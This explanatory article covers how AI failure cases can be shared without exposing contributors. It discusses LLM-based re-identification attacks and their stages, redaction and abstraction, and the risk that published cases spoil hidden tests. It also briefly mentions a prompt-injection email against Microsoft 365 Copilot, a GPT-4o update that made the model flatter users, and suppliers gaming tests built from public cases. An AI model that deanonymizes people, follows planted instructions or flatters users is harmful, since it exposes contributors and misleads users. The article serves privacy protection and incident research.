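# Protecting contributors when AI failure cases are shared: re-identification, tiered access and hidden tests

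## What an AI failure case contains and who is exposed by sharing it

An AI failure case is a record of one occasion on which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or did its task wrongly. Regulators, companies, researchers and volunteers collect these records to warn others about what went wrong, just as airlines and hospitals collect accident reports. Cases need detail to be useful, but the detail creates two risks. Readers can use it to identify the people and organisations in the case, and the company behind the AI system can learn which tests to prepare for. Rewritten records, consent forms, independent trustees, legal protections, restricted access and secret test sets are all ways to reduce these risks while keeping the cases useful.

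A contributor is a person or organisation that supplies a failure case or whose information is in it. This includes a patient whose record appears in a log, even if nobody asked the patient. A supplier is the company that develops or sells the AI system that failed.

### Why bodies collect failure cases

A collector may want to warn other users, find the cause, reproduce the fault or build a test from it, and each aim requires more detail than the one before. A warning requires the product's name and a sentence about what it did. Finding the cause requires the sequence of events. Reproducing the fault requires everything the system received, and building a test also requires a statement of what the system should have done.

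Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They distinguish two purposes of reporting: learning, and accountability, which means holding someone responsible through penalties or corrective orders. Few systems achieve both, since a company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes, and the choice between them is still open for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that official reporting templates require quite different information, which they attribute to a lack of agreement on what the reports are for. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of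 the incidents, so much of the information collectors want depends on a person noticing the problem.

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts the discharge letter, which tells the family doctor what medicines to continue. On a Sunday in March, the tool drafted a letter for an 84-year-old woman who had moved from the cardiology ward to a rehabilitation ward three days earlier. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers her risk of a stroke. When she changed wards, the record system closed her first medication list and opened a second, and the apixaban stayed on the first with a note to carry it over. The nurses followed the note, but the tool read only the second list and left the drug out of the letter. A junior doctor signed the letter without noticing the omission, and the woman went home. That evening her daughter phoned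 to ask why the tablets had stopped. The pharmacist on duty found the omission, corrected the letter before the woman missed a dose, and now wants to report the failure.

### What it takes to reproduce the fault

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps. The discharge tool is a simple agent that queries the hospital's record system. When a program mislabels a single X-ray, the image and the wrong label may be enough to reproduce the error. But an agent can go wrong at any step, so somebody has to keep a record of the steps.

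Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent's security failure should contain, and they note that the same description could serve for failures with no attacker. The report should include the full messages between user and agent, the text the model produced while reasoning, and all the data the agent read or wrote, including its memory and the origin or version of every outside source. It should list the tools the agent could have used and those it did use, with what it sent them and what they returned. It should also show whose identity the agent acted under, who delegated the task, which authentication tokens it presented, and how much freedom it was designed to have and actually had. If several agents worked together, the report should include the messages between them.

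In the pharmacist's case, the letter alone doesn't show why apixaban was left out. The decisive item would be one exchange in the tool log, containing the agent's query for the woman's medicines and the record system's response. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts an agent's errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. If apixaban was missing from the response, the agent had no chance to include it, and the query needs fixing. If it was there, the agent may have overlooked it, read "carry over" as "stopped", or lost it while filling in the template.

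Ezell and colleagues also ask for the exact model and version, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The version matters because suppliers often change their models and cannot always foresee the effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

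Pustozerova and colleagues treat reproducing a fault and proving what happened as separate aims, and proof requires logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The difference matters for privacy because an engineer can reproduce the missing apixaban using a fictional patient with the same pair of medication lists, without losing anything, but a forensic record loses much of its value once somebody edits it.

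Both aims depend on the logs still existing. The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not specify log fields for tool calls or changes to memory. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

No single party holds the whole record either. The pharmacist has the letter and the patient's chart. The hospital's IT department probably has the query log, and the supplier has the reasoning text and the history of changes to the model. A complete case needs all three to contribute. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report include redacted logs while developers keep the full ones for investigators who ask. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish the evidence an organisation logs from the part it discloses,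 and say that where to draw the line is an open research question.

### What the public databases hold

The best-known public collections hold very little of this. The AI Incident Database grows through submissions from volunteers. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells its editors to base each entry on public documents and to describe the event in about 500 characters. The OECD's monitor, the other large collection, draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models select the events that qualify and write each summary from three articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD was also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

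*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). These entries are good for spotting broad trends, but Ezell and colleagues note that neither collection contains activity logs, system details or information about tools.

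Without them, even a well-studied failure can be hard to explain. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away private data. The public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

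*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap by coding 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents and similar systems for details such as the system's autonomy, its capabilities and how things went wrong. But it too depends on what others have published, and its analysis leaves out tool privileges and how well safeguards performed because the sources covered them too poorly.

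The pharmacist's case would probably not reach any of these collections. The woman came to no harm, so the event is at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and no newspaper has written about it. It is also not a "serious incident" that must be reported under the EU AI Act, because Sidhu and colleagues describe that term as based mainly on harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm when something outside the system prevents the injury, as the daughter's telephone call did, but an editor would still need a public source. If the pharmacist had caught the gap while the letter was a draft, Atherton and McGregor's rules would normally exclude the case.

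The number of cases missed this way is hard to estimate, but Mengesha and colleagues tried to do so for one harm: conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They estimated that there were about four million such conversations in 2025, extrapolating from figures that OpenAI had published about its own users. In the OECD monitor, which collects press reports, they found three individual cases for that year after removing duplicates and general stories. The two numbers count different things and the larger one is rough, but press reports can't be expected to capture many private conversations. Failures that the press doesn't report have to be collected from the people who were there.

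### Exposure, and to whom

Each of those people has something to lose. The pharmacist worries about the employer, because the hospital chose the tool and the report shows that a colleague signed a faulty letter. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, Turri (2026) proposed a reporting channel that removes identities, so that engineers and whistleblowers could share failures in detail without fear of repercussion. The idea is plausible, but Turri offered no data on how many more people would come forward.

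Sharing a failure case exposes the patient to the public. A log of what the agent read will include her age, her medicines and her movements through the hospital. A shopping or office agent's log might instead hold a customer's messages or browsing history.

The hospital faces risks from competitors, and from the courts if a patient sues. Publishing only totals does not fully remove these risks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how a rival could file crafted reports of its own and combine them with the published totals to infer details of someone else's incident. In the simplest version, the rival subtracts its own reports from the totals to see what is left.

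A full agent report can help attackers target the supplier, because it lists the system's tools, permissions and trust boundaries. If it includes an authentication token that still works, attackers could use it to get into the system. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could even cause an incident at an organisation that has a duty to report, purely to get its secrets into the report.

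Removing names gives only partial protection. A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or account number, identifies someone by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a job title or a date, does not identify anyone alone but can do so when combined with others. Re-identification is linking a record without direct identifiers back to a person or organisation, and language models can now do much of that work.

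The terms "confidential", "anonymous" and "pseudonymous" are often confused. Wei and Heim sort reports by who has access to the reporter's identity. In a confidential report, the receiver knows who reported but the public does not, while in an anonymous report neither knows. A pseudonymous record replaces the name with a code, and anyone who holds the key can use it to identify the person. Confidentiality is practical because the receiver can call the pharmacist and ask what the carry-over note said. A web form without a name field does not make a report anonymous if the story identifies the pharmacist.

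In the invented case, the details divide like this:

| Detail in the report | Use in reproducing the fault | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's name and email address | None | Straight to the pharmacist |
| Name of the hospital, Sunday in March | Little, once someone has saved the logs | To the pharmacist, if only one was on duty |
| Age 84, cardiology to rehabilitation | Little; any move that splits the medication list will do | To the patient, for staff and acquaintances |
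| The daughter's telephone call | None | To the family, and to the pharmacist for anyone who remembers the call |
| Old list closed, new list opened, apixaban carried over by a note | Essential | To the hospital, if few others set up their records this way |
| The query to the record system and its answer | Essential | To the hospital through local field names, and to the patient if the data are real |
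| Version and settings of the tool | Essential | To the supplier, and to the hospital if few others run that version |

An engineer can study the failure without the name, the age or the telephone call, but needs the version of the tool. If only two hospitals run that version, anyone who knows this can narrow the source to those two. A colleague who remembers the Sunday can recognise the case from even less information.

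### The case as a hidden test

The other risk is that sharing a failure case could spoil it as a hidden test, which is a test item that evaluators keep from suppliers so that a score shows ability and not familiarity. Failure cases are good raw material for such tests because they contain faults that test designers did not think of. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. The benchmark covers three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces and none of its 92 failures that involved no attacker. The missing apixaban is a failure of this kind. Kumar and colleagues report that the registry's records already supply starting points for new test scenarios.

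An evaluator can easily turn the pharmacist's case into a test by writing a fictional patient record with two medication lists and a carry-over note, running the tool, and checking whether the letter includes the blood thinner, apixaban. But if the case is public, the supplier can add a rule that looks for apixaban, or the text can end up in a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. Either way, the score goes up even though the tool may still drop an epilepsy drug for the next patient who changes wards.

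Removing the pharmacist and the patient from the record does not protect the test, because an engineer needs the same details the test is built from: two lists, a note and a query that reads only one of the lists. Withholding the case from the supplier would protect the test, but it would also keep the case from the company best placed to repair the tool, while hospitals go on using the tool to write letters.

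## How contributors are identified from redacted reports

A redacted report still points to everyone who fits the details left in it. To estimate how many people that is, multiply the population by the share of people who fit each detail:

expected matches = population × share fitting detail 1 × share fitting detail 2 × …

The formula assumes that the details are independent, so that fitting one makes a person neither more nor less likely to fit another.

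Details that look harmless separately can together narrow a report's possible authors to a few people. Suppose the pharmacist removes every name from the report about the missing apixaban. It still shows that a hospital pharmacist wrote it, which product failed, what kind of ward the patient was on, and the week. Say the country has 30,000 hospital pharmacists, of whom 2% work with the product, 5% cover that kind of ward and 10% were on duty that week (the figures are invented). The product narrows the candidates to 600, the ward to 30 and the week to 3.

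Three is only an average. The person who wrote the report fits the description, and on these figures there is about a 5% chance that nobody else does. Every further detail shrinks the group. If the report mentions the Sunday, and a third of the pharmacists on duty that week worked that day, the expected number drops to one.

Real details are seldom independent, so each share should be calculated only among people who match the earlier details. If hospitals bought the tool mainly for cardiology and rehabilitation, perhaps 20% of the pharmacists who use it cover such a ward, not 5%, and the group grows from 3 to 12. Correlation can also make the pharmacist easier to identify. If staff on those wards rarely worked that week, the last share might be 1% instead of 10%. The expected number then falls from 3 to 0.3, and the pharmacist who wrote the report is probably the only match. Multiplying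 national averages can therefore make the group look too large or too small. Counting the people on a real staff list is better, but a body that collects reports from many hospitals will rarely have one.

The minimum safe group size is a matter of convention. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which tests how much a medical AI system leaks about patients, counts the people in a hospital registry who fit the leaked facts and treats a group of ten or fewer as re-identifiable. It takes this threshold from the US agency that runs Medicare, which suppresses any table cell with fewer than 11 patients. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) cites a nearly identical risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven, used by Ontario's privacy commissioner. The pharmacist's group of three is too small under both thresholds.

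Huang and colleagues also offer a way to measure the group's size when the record is free text and the shares can't be looked up in a table. They run a chosen attack on documents whose subjects they know, and use the results to set a cutoff. For each new document, the attack then produces a shortlist, and the shortlists contain the right person in, say, 90% of cases. A shortlist of three is a sign to redact further or withhold the document. The guarantee covers only the attack they tested, with the knowledge they gave it, so the calibration must be repeated for a new model or a richer database. A report's level of risk therefore depends on who reads it.

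### From matching tables to reading prose

Latanya Sweeney showed more than twenty years ago that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on IMDb, using only a few preferences per person.

Both attacks relied on data in tables. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that ordinary writing stayed fairly safe for years afterwards, because an attacker needed either structured data or a skilled investigator with hours to spend, and few targets justified that much time. Large language models (LLMs) can now do the reading that once required a skilled investigator.

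Lermen and colleagues split the attack into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. First, a language model reads the text and lists details that bear on the writer's identity, such as a job, a city or an unusual interest. The attacker then converts these details into an embedding, a string of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meaning, and retrieves the nearest profiles from a large collection. Next, a model compares the text with each retrieved profile and looks for agreements and contradictions. Finally, calibration gives the best match a confidence score so the attacker can discard weak guesses.

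They tested the stages by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Recall is the share of findable people the attack finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. With the threshold set for 99% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method had a recall of 0.1%. Embedding search reached 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised recall to 45.1%.

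A larger pool of accounts gave people little protection. When the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The amount each person had written mattered much more. In a separate test on Reddit users who discussed films, the attack identified 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. By the same logic, a hospital that files ten failure cases under one code number is easier to identify than a hospital that files one.

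Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a patient human could have followed most of these clues, but doing so is now cheaper. Their web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports spending less than $0.50 and about four minutes on each transcript. At these prices, a person could process a thousand failure cases for a few thousand dollars at most, without deciding beforehand whom to look for. Reporters used to be fairly safe because they weren't important enough to investigate, but that protection is mostly gone.

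Re-identification also requires less expertise than it used to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents that had only plain-language instructions, so nobody had to design an algorithm. Each agent had to pick one person out of 1,000 from a few ratings with errors added. Given two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original hand-built method. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, so the advantage over the original method depended on the model.

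### What the attacks achieved

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they used AI at work. It had redacted some details. What the interviewees had agreed to is disputed. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists, each of which began with a question about a recent research project. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned a published work, and an agent searched the web for each publication. The agent rated its confidence in seven of the matches as "very high". Li checked those seven by hand and accepted six.

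That is a quarter of the interviews that mentioned a publication and about 5% of all the scientists. Some of the six works were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with several authors doesn't show which of them was interviewed. Li also had no list of true names to check against, so the count depends on one reader's judgement. It may well be too low for today, because some interviewees described papers that had not yet come out, and every new publication gives an attacker more to match. Failure cases can also become easier to trace over time. The pharmacist's report might be untraceable in April but easy to trace in September if the hospital presents its own account of the apixaban problem at a conference.

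Lermen and colleagues attacked the same collection and identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. They too had to judge the matches by hand, and rejected two others. For a test with known answers, they took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, handles and web addresses from what the users had written. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. It gave no answer for most of the rest.

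Lermen and colleagues say that people who had linked their real names to their accounts were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The same agent did worse on Reddit users who had asked for career advice. It identified 9 of 36, probably because many of their posts discussed software jobs in general terms, without naming an employer or a project. A short failure report is more like those posts than like years of Hacker News comments.

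Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, dealt with the missing answers by building interviews around 822 people whose names they knew. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model turned those public facts into invented interviews in the style of Anthropic's, and the team removed direct identifiers. Human judges correctly told the invented interviews from real ones 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

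Wen and Li then had 15 configurations of AI models try to name the person behind each interview. The best five included the right name among their candidates for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Three open-weight models identified the person in 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Keeping readers off the internet may therefore not be enough to protect records, because a model running on a disconnected computer could still identify the person. And because anyone can download and run open-weight models, an AI company's own safeguards can't be the main defence. With names and other listed entities masked, at least one model could still identify most of the people in a sample.

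The 48% figure comes from people who had all put their names and work online, so it is not an estimate for the general public. Even among them, results varied by occupation, and counting only confident answers, the models identified professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. A professor's subject, employer and publications are all indexed and together usually fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Wen and Li ran an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and got 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs, again without true names to confirm them. That attack used a stricter test and a smaller model, which explains some of the gap from 48%. Much of the rest is probably because the web holds little about most workers.

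A hospital pharmacist may have a LinkedIn page, but nothing online is likely to connect it with a discharge letter from a Sunday in March. When the right person did appear in the search results, the models identified them in 91.2% of cases. Most of a contributor's protection in these experiments came from being hard to find through search. Contributors have little control over this, because an employer's staff page or a colleague's post can remove that protection.

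None of this material is an AI failure log. In the closest test, Ko and colleagues gave an agent with web access 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained personal matters, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent named one person, and the researchers could confirm the name was correct because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 possible users. Place, affiliation, research topic and the dates of events, spread across several turns of conversation, each narrowed the possibilities a little. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group. The researchers also selected 40 search histories, released by the internet company AOL in 2006, that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. From these, an agent produced 10 names that public evidence supported. Ko and colleagues warn that such counts can't show how often linkage would succeed in practice,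 because public records that could confirm a match are scarce.

They also found that models sometimes identify people without being asked to. In one experiment, they gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77% of these runs, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. A safety researcher who gives an agent failure cases and some public data and asks it to find patterns could learn a contributor's identity without asking for it.

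### Strangers, colleagues and suppliers

All these experiments assume the attacker is an outsider who has the web or another data set for comparison. In the pharmacist's case, an outsider could use only some of the shares in the calculation. A press release might list the hospitals that bought the product, and an online profile might mention a ward. Duty rosters are not public, so the outsider could narrow the search to about 30 people at best, or to 600 if the profiles don't mention wards. Narrowing it further would take luck, such as finding a phrase in the report that the pharmacist has also used in public.

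A colleague starts with a different set of candidates, the hospital's own staff. If the hospital employs 15 pharmacists and only one worked that Sunday, a colleague can identify the contributor from the roster. Someone who remembers the daughter's call doesn't need the roster. Re-identification by colleagues requires no AI, which is probably why the recent experiments cover it so little.

Employers can identify a contributor from memory and from their logs. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), an FBI agent's account of a leak investigation, describes how a US government agency looked for the person who had sent one of its classified reports to a news outlet. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report. Their desk computers showed that one of them had been in email contact with the outlet, and according to the affidavit that person admitted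 sending it. Two sets of routine records had narrowed the search from the whole workforce to one person. A hospital could do the same with its patient records. The system will normally show who opened the woman's chart that evening, and the corrected letter probably includes the pharmacist's login.

*West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021), an independent review for the English health service, describes how managers at West Suffolk Hospital tried to find out which member of staff had written an anonymous letter. The letter, sent to the widower of a patient who died there, accused the hospital of covering up an earlier incident in which an anaesthetist had injected himself with drugs while responsible for a patient. The managers assumed that the writer had looked up the widower's address in the patient's electronic record. The record's access logs listed 201 people. The managers cut the list to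 131, wrote to all of them to ask why they had opened the record, and ended with seven suspects, whom they asked for fingerprints and handwriting samples.

The supplier of the AI system may not know the pharmacist, but it may hold its own copy of the conversation. In a US search warrant that became public in October 2025, investigators asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from specific prompts and the responses to them. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that an undercover agent had been chatting with the suspected administrator of websites that hosted child abuse material, who described using ChatGPT and shared some of the text. Investigators requested the name, address, payment data and other conversations of whoever had entered the prompts. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

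A failure case that quotes a prompt word for word gives the supplier the same kind of search key. The passage that lets an engineer reproduce the fault is often long and unusual, so it is likely to match only one account. In the hospital's case, that account would identify the hospital and, if the tool records individual users, the person who was logged in. The supplier has a good reason to run the search, because finding the original session is the quickest way to find the fault.

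This route has several limits. Pfefferkorn notes that outsiders don't know how far back OpenAI can search for a given piece of text, how much work it takes, or whether free and paid accounts differ. A supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days will find nothing when a case appears half a year later. Paraphrasing the text prevents an exact match, although the time of the event, the version of the tool and an unusual sequence of queries might still be enough to identify the contributor. The warrant concerned a criminal suspect. It shows that a company could start from a piece of text and produce data on the user when a court ordered it to, but it is no evidence that any supplier has searched for a critic this way.

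Because of these differences, "anonymised" is a poor description of a report unless it also specifies who should be unable to identify the contributor. Replacing the hospital's name with "a large hospital" makes identification harder for a stranger but not for a colleague. Rewording the prompt hinders the supplier, but anyone with access to the staff roster can still use it to narrow down who the contributor was.

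### When the name is wrong

People who are correctly identified can lose a lot. Li notes that some of the interviewed scientists had criticised collaborators, admitted doubts about their own skills, or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. A wrong match exposes someone who was never interviewed to the same harm, and they may be unable to prove that they weren't involved.

Attackers get more names wrong when few of the people they are looking for can be found. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

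precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of writers who are in the attacker's pool of candidates. T is the share of those writers whom the attack names correctly, and M is the share whom it confuses with someone else. F is the share of writers outside the pool for whom the attack still names someone. For a hypothetical attack with T = 50%, M = 2% and F = 5%, precision (the share of names that are correct) is 96% if every writer is in the pool, 52% if one in ten is, and 9% if one in a hundred is.

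A careful attacker can stay accurate by naming someone only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, used this way, their attack could still find about 9% of the writers who were in the pool at 90% precision, even if only one writer in 10,000 was in it. Not every attacker will be careful, and the models' confidence is more reliable for some groups than for others. In the tests by Wen and Li, 90% of confident answers about professors were right, but only 48% of those about actors. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

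The search at West Suffolk went wrong in much the way the formula describes. Paper records and printed labels also carried the widower's address, and some computers in the operating theatres needed no personal login, so the writer might not have been among the 201 names. Nobody could explain to Outram how the list had been cut from 131 people to seven. The managers then sent handwriting from five suspects to an expert, without saying that the list had included 131 people. The expert judged it "more likely than not" that one of the five had addressed the envelope, which is the fourth of five levels on the scale that British forensic scientists use. A second expert, hired by that suspect, challenged the finding. The hospital added the letter to a disciplinary case against a doctor who had openly raised concerns about the anaesthetist. Outram concluded that the accusation was unjust and the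 search for the author futile. Six of the seven suspects were still distressed and angry fifteen months later.

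## Rewriting cases so that they teach without identifying

Contributors have little control over who tries to identify them, so collectors try to reduce the identifying information in each case. Abstraction means rewriting a case to remove details about the contributor while keeping the pattern of failure. An editor removes direct identifiers, makes times, places and roles less specific, replaces verbatim text, separates the causal pattern from its setting, and merges similar cases. The editor then tries to re-identify contributors from the result.

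### The pharmacist's case, step by step

Suppose the pharmacist sends in this report (all the names are invented):

> I am Dana Hale, a pharmacist at Eastmoor Hospital. On Sunday 15 March, version 4.2 of the discharge tool drafted a letter for Ruth Ames (84), who had moved from cardiology to rehabilitation the previous Thursday. Her apixaban was still on the cardiology list with the note "carry over, see old chart". The letter left it out, and Dr Lin signed it. Ruth's daughter rang that evening to ask why the tablets had stopped. I corrected the letter before Ruth missed a dose.

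The direct identifiers are the easiest details to remove: the four names, and any record numbers, logins and authentication tokens in attached logs. Software can find most of these, but it will leave the mention of Sunday, the pharmacist's job and the move from cardiology to rehabilitation, because none of them is a direct identifier.

Coarsening replaces a precise detail with a broader one that is still true. In the earlier calculation, the product, the ward and the week narrowed 30,000 hospital pharmacists to 3. Changing "Sunday 15 March" to "this year" raises the expected number to 30, and removing the ward as well raises it to 600. Changing "pharmacist" to "member of staff" adds every doctor and nurse who uses the tool. Removing the ward enlarges the group twentyfold, compared with tenfold for the week, so an editor who must keep one of them should keep the week, unless the ward helps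 to explain the fault.

Replacing verbatim text makes it harder for the supplier to find the original session by searching its logs. The note "carry over, see old chart" becomes "an instruction to continue the medicine", and a description replaces the tool's query to the record system. However, the exact words may have caused the failure. If "old chart" led the tool to treat the medicine as no longer current, the paraphrase omits the cause.

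The editor separates the causal pattern from its setting by asking, for each remaining detail, whether the fault would have happened without it. The tool would presumably have failed a patient of 50 as well as one of 84, so the age can go. With a single medication list there would have been nothing to miss, so the two lists stay. Other details are harder to judge. Even the Sunday could be part of the cause, if the record system copies medicines from old lists to new ones only on weekday nights. The letter alone also doesn't show where the apixaban was lost. An editor who writes "the tool read only the new list" without seeing the logs presents a guess as a finding, and later readers cannot correct it. The editor should therefore state whether anyone has confirmed the cause.

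Next, the editor looks for similar cases to merge. Say two other hospitals have reported that the same tool left out a drug, one an epilepsy drug after a move from surgery to intensive care, the other insulin after a move between general wards. The editor keeps only what is true of all three cases, so "apixaban" becomes "a medicine" and the daughter's telephone call is cut. The cases have to come from different contributors, because a text merged from ten reports by one hospital would still describe only that hospital. If no second case has arrived, the collector must either publish the single case or wait, and other hospitals go without a warning while it waits.

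The last step is to try to identify people or products from the rewritten case. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out a usable standard, taken from European and British data protection guidance. Nobody should be able to isolate one person through a unique combination of details, link the data to information about that person held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. The standard assumes a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source, and Anthropic assumes this person also has the most capable AI models. Before it released some statistics on the use of its assistant Claude, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in AI credits to try to re-identify the data. The team identified no users, but it linked one category to a popular open-source project because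 the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. An abstracted case could reveal the discharge tool in the same way if it repeats the product's own terms.

Anthropic's intruder is an outsider, but a failure case also needs a tester who has the hospital's duty roster and another who has the supplier's logs. The second tester will be hard to arrange without telling the supplier about the case. Testers who use AI models should check whether a blank answer means the model found nothing or withheld a name. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names for 143 interviews, even though its searches had found the right name for 62% of them.

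After all six steps, the pharmacist's case might read:

> This year, more than one hospital reported that an AI tool for drafting discharge letters had left out a medicine the patient still needed. Each patient had changed wards during the stay, and the record system had closed the old medication list and opened a new one. The missing medicine was on the old list, marked to be continued, but the letters contained only medicines from the new list. A clinician approved each letter without noticing the omission. The suspected cause is that the tool requested only the open list, but this has not been confirmed from logs.

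A pharmacist elsewhere can act on the rewritten case by checking the old list whenever a patient has changed wards. A colleague at Eastmoor who remembers the daughter's call may still suspect where the case came from, although the text now also fits events at two other hospitals.

An engineer can do much less with the abstract. It omits the version and settings, so the engineer can't tell whether an update has already fixed the fault. It also omits the query and the record system's response, so the engineer can't check the suspected cause. The engineer can still invent a patient with two lists and run the tool. If the medicine is missing from the letter, the abstract was enough to reproduce the fault. If the letter is complete, the engineer can't tell whether the supplier has repaired the tool or the test left out whatever triggered the fault, such as the words "old chart" or the weekend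 timing.

### How much protection rewriting gives

The closest available test of these steps used interviews, not failure cases. Wen and Li edited 143 of their invented interviews containing real people's details, producing several versions of each, and had 12 configurations of AI models try to name the person. At least one configuration had already identified every person in this sample, which is why accuracy on the originals is so high. The accuracy figures are useful for comparing defences, but they don't estimate anyone's overall risk.

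| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Mean accuracy of the attackers | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase learned spans | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Redact learned spans | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Substitute false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

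Masking named entities, which is roughly the first step of abstraction, uses software to blank out names of people, organisations, places and the like. After masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews, the same share that the best model, Kimi K3, achieved alone. The best attacker matters more to a contributor than the mean, because one success is enough, and the mean includes weak attackers such as GPT-4.1 Mini without web search. Masking does so little because it leaves the ordinary phrases that describe a role, a project or a span of years.

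The "learned spans" are passages that helped identify people in earlier attacks. One model read the attackers' searches and marked the words in each interview that had led to the person. Wen and Li then trained a small open-weight model to find such passages in new text. It found only about half of what the first model had marked, but redacting what it found still cut the attacks' mean accuracy by more than half. An organisation could run a model of this size on its own computers instead of sending unredacted cases to an AI company.

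After editing, each text was still an interview in which one person talked about their work over eight answers, so none of these treatments is full abstraction. The final version of the pharmacist's case is a single paragraph with no speaker. It should be considerably harder to trace, but the experiment didn't measure that. The attackers were also all strangers with no access to rosters or logs.

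### Why false details damage evidence

Substituting false details gave attackers the lowest mean accuracy and stopped all of them on 44 of the 143 interviews, but its average advantage over redaction was under one percentage point, and the best attacker did about equally well against both. Several of the reasoning models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed this to transcription errors, and still gave the right name. Changing the drug or the ward and leaving the rest of a report alone may therefore protect contributors little better than redaction. It may also lead an attacker who believes the false details to accuse somebody who had nothing to do with the case.

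Readers cannot protect themselves from being misled by details the editor has changed. Suppose the editor replaces apixaban with an antibiotic, and a move between wards with a transfer between hospitals. A pharmacist reading the case will check patients transferred between hospitals and miss those who only changed wards. The supplier will look for a failure after a transfer, find none, and may conclude that the report was mistaken. Anyone counting cases by type of drug will list this one under antibiotics instead of anticoagulants.

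Once readers know that some details are false but not which ones, they have reason to doubt even those the editor didn't change, such as the two medication lists. Replacing "apixaban" with "a medicine" loses information, but the description stays true and an engineer can rely on it.

### Publishing counts instead of cases

A collector can also leave out the story and publish only how often each kind of failure occurs. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend this for standardised reports on agents. They advise replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. Their example is VERIS, a common vocabulary for recording security incidents. They would vary the amount of detail depending on whether the report is for the public, for reproducing the fault, or for a court.

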